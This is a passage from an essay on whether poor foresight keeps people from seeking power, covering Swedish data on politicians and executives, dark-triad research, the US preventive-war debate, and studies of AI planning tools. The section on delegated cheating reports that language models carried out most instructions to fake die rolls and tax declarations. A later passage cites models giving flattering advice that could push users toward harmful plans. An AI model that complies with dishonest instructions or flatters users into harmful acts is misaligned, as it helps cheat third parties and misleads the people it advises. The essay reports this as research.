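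This counts against the foresight hypothesis. If most people stayed out of politics because they couldn't see what a council seat would do for them, people with more foresight should be much more common among candidates. The evidence isn't conclusive, for two reasons. Parties need names to fill their lists, so someone in 30th place may be standing only as a favour to a friend. Earning well for one's age and job is also only an indirect sign of foresight.

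Able people also have more to lose by going into politics. Doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists had higher cognitive scores than mayors. Mayors scored the same as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees but earned substantially less. Where mayors were paid more relative to local earnings, the top politicians tended to be more able, so low pay probably keeps some able people out. A surgeon may foresee what she could do as mayor and still decide that it isn't worth giving up surgery.

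Yet able people also stood for parties that had almost no chance of getting anyone into a full-time post. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that these candidates must have had strong motives other than pay. Earlier interviews and surveys in Sweden suggest that they cared about policy and enjoyed the company of other people in politics. On this account, people enter politics partly because they like it, and cleverness helps them more once they are there.

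The Swedish data include a small group of political scientists, who had some of the highest cognitive scores. Political scientists presumably know more than almost anyone about how people get into office, yet most of them study elections without standing in them. Those in the data also had some of the lowest leadership scores, which military psychologists based on interviews with the men at about 18. They may have lacked the temperament for politics, or the wish to be in it, but it's unlikely that they stayed out because they didn't know how to get in.

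### Able men who never ran a large company

Top jobs are similarly scarce in business. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), used the military's scores for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets, scored above 83% of men on the cognitive test and above 92% on the psychologists' interview. On a measure combining these scores with height, the median large-company chief executive was above 95% of men.

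More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the typical chief executive of a large company. About 18,000 of them worked as managers, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. For every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 men with better scores were in lower-level management. Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't explain why talented people don't become chief executives.

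They are right, but mainly because there are so few large companies. If 100 equally able managers want the same job, 99 won't get it, and none of those 99 is showing restraint. The other two thirds of the high scorers are more informative. They became engineers, programmers, doctors and teachers, so most of them weren't competing for the job. Some may never have thought about management, while others may have considered it and preferred engineering.

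The psychologists' interview was the best predictor of who would run a company, counting for 58% of the combined score, compared with 31% for the cognitive test. But conscripts got higher marks both for persistence, which is part of carrying out plans, and for willingness to take responsibility, which is close to wanting to be in charge. So we can't tell from a high mark whether a young man was good at carrying out plans or liked giving orders, which is the distinction we most need to make.

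Height made up the other 12%, so a centimetre of height was worth about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. Tall men are not known for planning further ahead, so their advantage may come from boards that like tall leaders, a healthy childhood or greater confidence. A similar preference for clever men could explain part of their advantage too. Companies choose their chief executives, so the executives' traits partly reflect what the companies were looking for.

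Capable people can be overrepresented among the powerful even if they are no more likely than others to seek power. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, half of them good planners and half poor planners, and one in ten of each group seeks office. That makes 500 candidates from each group. If good planners have an 8% chance of winning and poor planners 2%, the town ends up with 40 office-holders who are good planners and 10 who are poor ones. A visitor who saw that 80% of office-holders were good planners might wrongly conclude that good planning makes people seek power.

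The visitor would also find that everyone in office had wanted to be there, and might wrongly conclude that able people are ambitious. Looking only at office-holders leaves out the 4,500 able people who never ran for office. A better study would ask conscripts at 18 how much they wanted to run a company or a town, and separately measure how well they plan. It would then compare men who were equally ambitious but differed in planning ability, and count failed attempts to gain these positions as well as successful ones.

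### Whether clever people have fewer scruples

Comparing able people with others would be misleading if able people were also much kinder or much more ruthless. For example, if able people saw more ways to get power but were also more reluctant to hurt anyone, the two effects might cancel out, and we would wrongly conclude that foresight makes no difference.

Psychologists have studied something close to this through the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Roughly, these are a readiness to manipulate people, a sense of superiority, and a mixture of callousness and impulsiveness. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite ideas, that clever people are more likely to be nasty because they are better at avoiding the consequences, and that less clever people manipulate others to make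 up for what they can't achieve in more respectable ways. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the three traits lay between −0.05 and 0.03, which supports neither idea.

A newer meta-analysis by Moritz Michels, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, covers 143 studies and reaches much the same result. Machiavellianism and narcissism each correlated with intelligence at about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Psychopathy correlated at about −0.08, so we would expect someone with an IQ of 130 to score only about 0.15 standard deviations below average for psychopathy. This small link came from the impulsive and criminal side of the trait. The tendency to charm and manipulate people had no apparent link with intelligence.

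The question isn't fully settled. When Michels pooled the original data on 966 people from seven studies, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.32. Those people had high psychopathy scores and an average IQ of about 93, so they are a poor guide to ambitious professionals. In the other direction, *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a more recent meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that linked Machiavellianism to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

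Dark traits are also weak evidence of who wants power. Hedrih (2026), in *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values*, reports on a meta-analysis in which people with these traits tended to put more weight on self-enhancement, a group of values that normally includes power and achievement. If high intelligence generally led people to value power for themselves, we might expect more intelligent people to have somewhat darker personalities, but on the whole they don't.

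This is only a mild problem for the foresight hypothesis, which doesn't require clever people to be vain or callous. Ruth could see further, seek more power and still want it only for the river. The tests also rely mostly on self-reports, and a very clever manipulator might avoid agreeing that manipulating people is a good idea. These results are useful mainly because they make it less likely that kindness is masking a large effect of foresight.

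None of them shows whether cleverness helps ruthless people get further, and Michels notes that little research has examined how the two traits together affect people's lives.

### The chance to strike first

Between 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some Americans thought their country should attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets could build their own or, after the first Soviet test, before they could build many. Some very capable people considered this opportunity for lasting supremacy, and officials wrote down their reasons for refusing it. The power would have belonged to a country, so the case is only indirect evidence about personal ambition.

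The best-known supporter of such a war was John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, who had also helped design the bomb. He is usually quoted as saying that if you propose bombing the Russians tomorrow, he asks why not today, and if you say five o'clock, he asks why not one o'clock. The quotation comes from *Passing of a Great Mind*, an article by Clay Blair that *Life* magazine published in February 1957, about two weeks after von Neumann died. Blair dates the remark to 1950 but does not say who heard it, so the exact words are uncertain. The attitude is consistent with what von Neumann told a Senate committee in 1955, that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most people.

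If Blair's date is right, the monopoly had already ended, and the argument for haste was that the American lead would shrink every year. James Fearon's ruler with a growing rival reasons the same way. Von Neumann wanted to attack sooner because he looked further ahead than most people.

But other extraordinarily able people looked at the same dangers and reached different conclusions. In October 1949, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi advised the government that the hydrogen bomb was an evil thing in any light, and that starting to develop one would be wrong on ethical principles. They were discussing a weapon rather than a war, but they understood as well as anybody what it could do, so differences in foresight are unlikely to explain why they and von Neumann disagreed.

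The government's own reasoning appears in NSC 68, a secret report that officials from the State and Defense Departments, led by Paul Nitze, gave President Truman in April 1950. They called one argument for war powerful in the light of history: free countries might be unable to mobilize against the Soviet Union except in a war. They still rejected war, for two sets of reasons.

The first concerned whether the attack would work. Nitze and his colleagues thought that atomic bombs could do great damage but would not force the Soviet leaders to surrender. Soviet troops could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe that the attack was supposed to protect.

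These doubts had support elsewhere in the government. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon had studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself bring about surrender. The United States had not had a better opportunity earlier, since it had only about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. By 1950 it had about 300, but the Soviet Union had by then tested its own atomic bomb.

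The second set of reasons was at least partly moral. Nitze and his colleagues wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just or that the government had honestly tried to find a peaceful settlement. Even more people abroad would share these doubts, which would make it hard to create a satisfactory international order after a victory.

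The last of these points is about consequences. Even someone with no scruples could see that it would be hard to rule a world full of people who think you a murderer. Much of the rest describes what other people would feel, as when Ruth worries about what the town will say. But Nitze and his colleagues also wrote that these considerations ruled out an attack unless a Soviet attack was already on its way or imminent, which is close to a side constraint.

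We can't tell whether the constraint would have held if the war had looked easy. To find out, we would have to give officials with the same morals a plan that was almost certain to work. Their doubts about feasibility were enough to stop a careful planner with no moral objection, and their moral objection, if they meant what they wrote, was enough to stop them without the doubts. If each reason was sufficient, we can't infer from the decision which one mattered. In Carlsmith's terms, the chance of success was low and inhibition was high.

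Officials who publicly advocated war also got into trouble. In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his remarks. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if given the order. Truman then said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries. The speech is weak evidence of Truman's private reasons for rejecting preventive war, but officials now knew that advocating it could damage their careers.

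Nitze and his colleagues still wanted the United States to be much stronger than the Soviet Union. They rejected one way of getting there, which they thought wrong and unlikely to work, and chose a slower and very expensive one. NSC 68 recommended a rapid build-up of military strength, and after the Korean War began in June 1950, American defence spending more than tripled within about three years.

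## Whether enhancement or planning tools would remove the brake

Giving Ruth a drug or an AI assistant that helped her plan would be closer to the counterfactual test than comparing her with more capable people. But the help might also change what she wants, and then we could not tell whether limited foresight or her values had restrained her.

### What each kind of help would change

With help, Ruth might see more strategies, such as how a newcomer gets onto the committee that issues the permits. She might carry out her plans better, so that she is still knocking on doors in the fifth week. Or she might come to want something different, such as being mayor for its own sake. Any of these could lead her to stand for office.

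Higher intelligence would mainly let her see more strategies and better predict where they lead. It would improve her perseverance less, since clever people also abandon good plans. It might change what she wants if some of her wants depend on mistakes.

Stimulants such as Ritalin can help people with attention disorders control their impulses. A similar drug might help Ruth keep canvassing, but it couldn't teach her the council's rules. By contrast, a drug that lowers a man's sex drive changes what he wants but not his ability to plan.

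An AI planning assistant could suggest routes onto the council and remind Ruth to follow them. It might also change her goals if she talked them over with it. And it could do some of the work, such as writing the complaint that would remove the absent councillor. Ruth would then need less perseverance and might feel less responsible for the result.

### A few people who would do harm

Cognitive enhancement means improving abilities such as memory and reasoning, perhaps with drugs, implants or genetic changes. Moral enhancement means giving people better motives. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement is dangerous unless moral enhancement goes with it. Their argument has five steps:

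1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or even individuals to harm millions of people.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want this, a population as large as ours is bound to include some of them, unless we improve people's morals on a large scale.
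4. We can't do that now and probably won't be able to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem, until effective moral enhancement arrives.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris attacks the first step with examples of people doing a lot of good quickly. In December 2009, passenger Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Vaccines take moments to give and have saved millions of lives.

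Persson and Savulescu answer in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that chances to save several lives are rare. Most people with a car could kill several pedestrians on any day, but may never get an opportunity to save as many. This is because a person's life depends on countless conditions, and removing one is enough to end it, while keeping someone alive means keeping them all in place.

The argument is right about people who want to kill and destroy, but it doesn't automatically carry over to people who want power. A would-be dictator has to keep a fragile system running. He needs soldiers who obey and officials who collect taxes, and any of them may let him down.

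The third step, which is closer to the question of restraint, assumes that a few people already have terrible aims and lack only the ability to achieve them. For these few, something like the foresight hypothesis would be true, even if values restrained everybody else. Harris replies that wickedness isn't the only danger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its village idiots, and expects cognitive enhancement to reduce idiocy. Persson and Savulescu agree that stupidity and negligence are dangerous too, but point out that this doesn't make wicked people any less dangerous.

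Harris also replies that better reasoning improves people morally. He thinks racism, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. In his view, education and upbringing are the only proven methods of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu accept that knowledge helps against racism but deny that it is enough, because people must also be strongly motivated to do what they know is right. Harris himself says we are "lamentably bad" at this. Persson and Savulescu give the example of paedophilia, where drugs that reduce the sex drive lower the risk of offending more effectively than any improvement in reasoning could.

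Each side seems right about different people. Suppose Ruth wanted to get rid of the absent councillor because she believed the dye works was bribing him. If she learned that this was false, she would leave him alone without any change in her basic values. But a man who enjoys controlling others may not be making any factual mistake. Better reasoning would make him more effective without giving him a reason to stop, so Harris's remedy is least likely to work on the people Persson and Savulescu fear most.

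Weakness of will restrains bad people too. A man with a vicious plan may never carry it out because he drinks too much and misses appointments. If a drug helped everyone act on their intentions, it would help both him and people who mean to give more to charity.

Harris also objects that people will keep dying of preventable diseases if we wait for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed pausing cognitive enhancement. They called progress worse in one respect, and they want scientists to pursue both kinds of enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that delaying cognitive enhancement would threaten moral enhancement too. Persson and Savulescu already accept that moral enhancement depends on continued scientific progress.

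Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that cognitive and moral enhancement are not really separate aims, because improving somebody's thinking partly requires promoting certain moral goods. If they are right, a large improvement in Ruth's foresight would probably change her values too. But we could improve it slightly, by telling her about the six-month rule on missed meetings, without making her a better or worse person.

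### Whether more intelligence would make people safer

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on making people much more intelligent, argues that doing so would lower the risk of AI wiping out humanity. His essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) shares Persson and Savulescu's starting point, that it is easier to hurt than to help, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Because doing good takes more ideas, Benson-Tilsen thinks extra intelligence adds more to our ability to do good than to do harm.

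Both conclusions could be true of different harms. Cleverness adds little to a knife attack but a good deal to an attack with a newly designed virus. Taking and keeping control of a country is also difficult and requires many good ideas. By Benson-Tilsen's own reasoning, extra intelligence should therefore help would-be rulers more than it helps vandals.

Benson-Tilsen also applies a "reversal test", which Bostrom helped to devise. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. He admits that this is not a proof. The first premise is doubtful, since less intelligent people might take longer to build dangerous technology.

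His argument about abundance fits the earlier account of restraint better. He expects more intelligent people to create a richer and healthier society, whose members would have less reason to try to gain power or take it from others. That would be true of Daniel, who had a use for power only because he might lose his comfortable life.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancement could be dangerous if only a few people had it. A minority with bad aims might get it, or those who had it might start to behave badly because nobody else could control them. He thinks the solution is to make it widely available, because the majority would then get better at controlling the few. This seems more promising for elections and police work than for weapons that work before anybody can respond.

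He also considers the objections that enhancing intelligence might lead more people to build dangerous AI, and that humanity may lack wisdom rather than IQ. He grants that both have some force, but answers that changing what clever people work on is itself a hard problem, and that wisdom requires a lot of thinking. These answers could justify almost any increase in intelligence. They also depend on timing, because people might use their new abilities to build something dangerous before using them to become wise.

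Another objection is that very clever people can deceive themselves. Benson-Tilsen replies that self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and that people rarely jump off roofs because they sincerely believe they can fly. More intelligent AI researchers might therefore see the danger in their work more vividly. This reply is less reassuring about the would-be leader in Yudkowsky's essay, who wrongly believes his intentions are good, because intentions are harder to check than the ability to fly.

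Some people fear that enhancement would multiply the sadism and will to power in nearly every human mind. Others reply that people don't seem to become more sadistic as they get smarter and have more options. The near-zero correlations between intelligence and the dark triad support this reply. But an enhanced person could do more harm without becoming any more sadistic, because they would be better able to act on the sadism they already have.

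### Whether thinking makes people more selfish

If people are generous because they haven't noticed how to profit from selfishness, they should become less generous when they stop to think. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this in 2012. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* explains that they suspected people learn to cooperate because it usually benefits them in daily life, and become selfish only when they reflect. In one of their experiments, anonymous players in groups of four could each contribute money to a common project. Players who had to decide quickly gave 8.6 percentage points more than those who had to wait.

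When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report* (2017), the difference in giving was practically zero (−0.37 points). About 66% of the people told to decide quickly took too long. When the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 points more, but this comparison is misleading. If generous people tend to decide quickly, excluding the slow ones makes the hurried group look more generous even if hurrying changed nobody's decision.

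Larger reviews also found little effect. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, by Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, combined 82 experiments with 29,087 participants and found a small positive effect of intuition on cooperation, which depended entirely on six experiments in which participants were told to rely on emotion instead of reason. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants and found an effect very close to zero.

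Individual experiments still give conflicting results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* used an improved method to keep people within the time limit and found that they cooperated more under time pressure. But in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, the clock also ran while people read the instructions, and this extreme pressure made them cooperate less.

On balance, a little extra thought doesn't seem to make people more selfish. This counts against the idea that everyday generosity is just a failure to notice an opportunity, since people who had time to notice were about as generous as the rest. It is much weaker evidence about slow routes to power, such as a ten-year plan for getting onto a council, because the players had only a few more seconds to think, one small sum to divide, and no strategy to discover.

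### Letting a machine cheat

Even if better foresight didn't change Ruth's scruples, a planning tool might weaken them in another way. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point. The real rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes would gain an extra 25 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

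| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants could already see that a six paid more than a two, so the program did not improve their foresight. Köbis and colleagues think it made cheating morally easier. With the dial, people could ask for more profit without telling the program to lie. In Carlsmith's terms, their inhibition fell while the odds and the prize stayed the same. The stakes were tiny, though, and someone who uses the dial to cheat for 25 cents might still hesitate to cheat in an election.

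People were less dishonest when they had to write instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from a machine than from another person. In a second task, where income was taxed to fund the Red Cross, they asked machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%.

The larger difference was in compliance. Human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat completely, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban at the end of the instructions usually worked best to prevent this, while general reminders about honesty did much less. Newer models may behave differently.

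People who want power usually need help. If Ruth asked a friend to send the complaint about the grieving councillor, the friend might refuse, and Ruth would have to face her disapproval. A compliant assistant would remove that obstacle, and a politician who wanted records altered would no longer have to find a dishonest clerk.

Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people acted more for the common good when artificial agents played for them in a game in which the group tries to avoid a shared loss. Players in that game had a selfish reason to want the group to succeed, unlike people reporting die rolls. Köbis and colleagues also found that 74% of their participants, including most of those who had cheated, would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

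### What people do with a machine's advice

Many people act on advice from AI. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British people discuss health, careers or relationships. Of those who talked to a language model for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but the advice brought no lasting improvement in their well-being. So a planning assistant could influence what people do, but it might not make them happier.

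Advice about strategy has a more mixed record. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides. In one game an AI advisor suggested moves, in another a coach commented on the players' own ideas, and in a third players could let the AI play a turn for them.

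Neither the advisor nor the coach measurably changed how much groups gained. Trades created more value when players used the advisor's suggestions, but players often changed or ignored them and went back to cautious, even swaps. Groups gained more when they could delegate turns, though this result was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, 44% of players would have chosen the advisor for another game, compared with 19% who would have chosen to delegate.

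Many players had good strategies available and a clear reason to use them, but still didn't. A sense of fairness may explain some of this, and one player didn't trust AI. They also had only 60 seconds for each turn, and the model used about ten of those. Ruth would have much longer to think about an assistant's plan for the council, but she too might weaken it until it resembled something she would normally do.

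Zhu and colleagues told players to maximize their gains, so the experiment could show changes in how well they did but not in what they wanted. Trials about careers are more useful for studying changes in aims because people choose their own goals. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 working adults to set three goals with an AI coach, after a written exercise, or with no help, and analysed data from 323 of them.

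Two weeks later, people who had used the coach rated their progress at 3.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.02 for those who had no help. People who did the written exercise rated theirs at 3.34, which was not clearly different from either. People with the coach had written much more specific goals and felt more accountable for reaching them. But their goals were no better matched to their own interests and values, and they were no more committed to those goals. The coach seems to have helped people mainly to carry out their goals, by making them feel that somebody would check on their progress.

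In another trial, Soh and colleagues had students, and then a national online sample, reflect on their careers over four days, either with a language model or in a written journal. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that those who talked to the model ended up less committed to their career plans. They may have noticed problems they had missed, which would be better foresight, or they may have started to want something else. Either way, being less committed to a career plan doesn't mean wanting more power.

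These trials did not measure how many people became more interested in power, but researchers could easily do so. Participants in Schimpf and colleagues' study wrote down about 300 goals in each group. Someone who didn't know which group a goal came from could mark every goal that involved managing people, running for office or gaining control of money. If the coach increased the number of these goals, researchers could ask the people who wrote them whether they had wanted these things before but not known how to get them.

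Flattery would make the answer harder to interpret. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which language models gave more flattering advice than people did. If imagined disapproval stops Ruth from sending the complaint, an assistant that praised the idea might supply the approval she needed to go ahead, without telling her anything new. But in another experiment the paper cites, few people took moral advice from an AI when the reasons for it were bad.

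### One person in a thousand

All these experiments compare averages, which could hide the people who matter most. Suppose that poor planning is the only thing stopping one person in 1,000 from seeking great power. If a tool fixes the planning of a million people, the number of new power-seekers is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 1{,}000.$$

The other 999,000 people would carry on as before. The foresight hypothesis would be false, because values or circumstances restrain nearly everybody. But the tool would still have produced 1,000 people who both seek great power and plan well.

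A trial of ordinary size would miss this. The 107 people with the AI coach in Schimpf and colleagues' analysis had only about a 10% chance of including one such person. Researchers would need about 3,000 people using a tool to have a 95% chance of including one, and they could not attribute a single case to the tool.

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. If it were one in 100,000, the tool would create only ten new power-seekers per million users. But a popular tool could reach far more than a million people. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) cite industry surveys suggesting that over half of American and British adults have used language models for guidance on their finances.

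People without scruples would also probably be overrepresented among the new power-seekers, because anyone with strong scruples has something besides poor planning to hold them back. Suppose that 10,000 of the million users feel no shame, in line with Byrnes's guess of about 1%, and that poor planning is the only thing restraining 5% of them, or 500 people. If the same is true of 0.05% of the other 990,000, that adds 495 people, and about half of the new power-seekers would come from 1% of the users.

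How much removing the brake matters depends on what people then try to do. Sweden has roughly 1,300 council seats for every million people, so 1,000 extra candidates would mostly give the parties more choice. Voters could reject the bad candidates, and the others might improve the councils.

It would be different if a single success could do permanent damage. Suppose each of $n$ power-seekers has a small chance $q$ of seizing power in a way that nobody can undo, and that their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

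$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 1,000 power-seekers each had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 10%. If the tool reached 100 million people and created 100,000 power-seekers with the same odds, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

This is the danger in Persson and Savulescu's third step, but Harris and Benson-Tilsen would point out that the same tool also helps the people trying to stop power-seekers. If better-informed voters, auditors and police cut each attempt's chance of success to one in 100,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 power-seekers succeeds falls to about 1%. With 100,000 power-seekers, it is still about 63%. Defenders therefore have to improve a great deal as the tool spreads, and do so before the first serious attempt.

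The number of people seeking power could even fall while the danger grew. An honest assistant might persuade 2,000 hopeless candidates to give up by showing them their real chances, and lead 1,000 other people to try by showing them a plan that could work. The total would fall by 1,000, but the people seeking power would be better at getting it.
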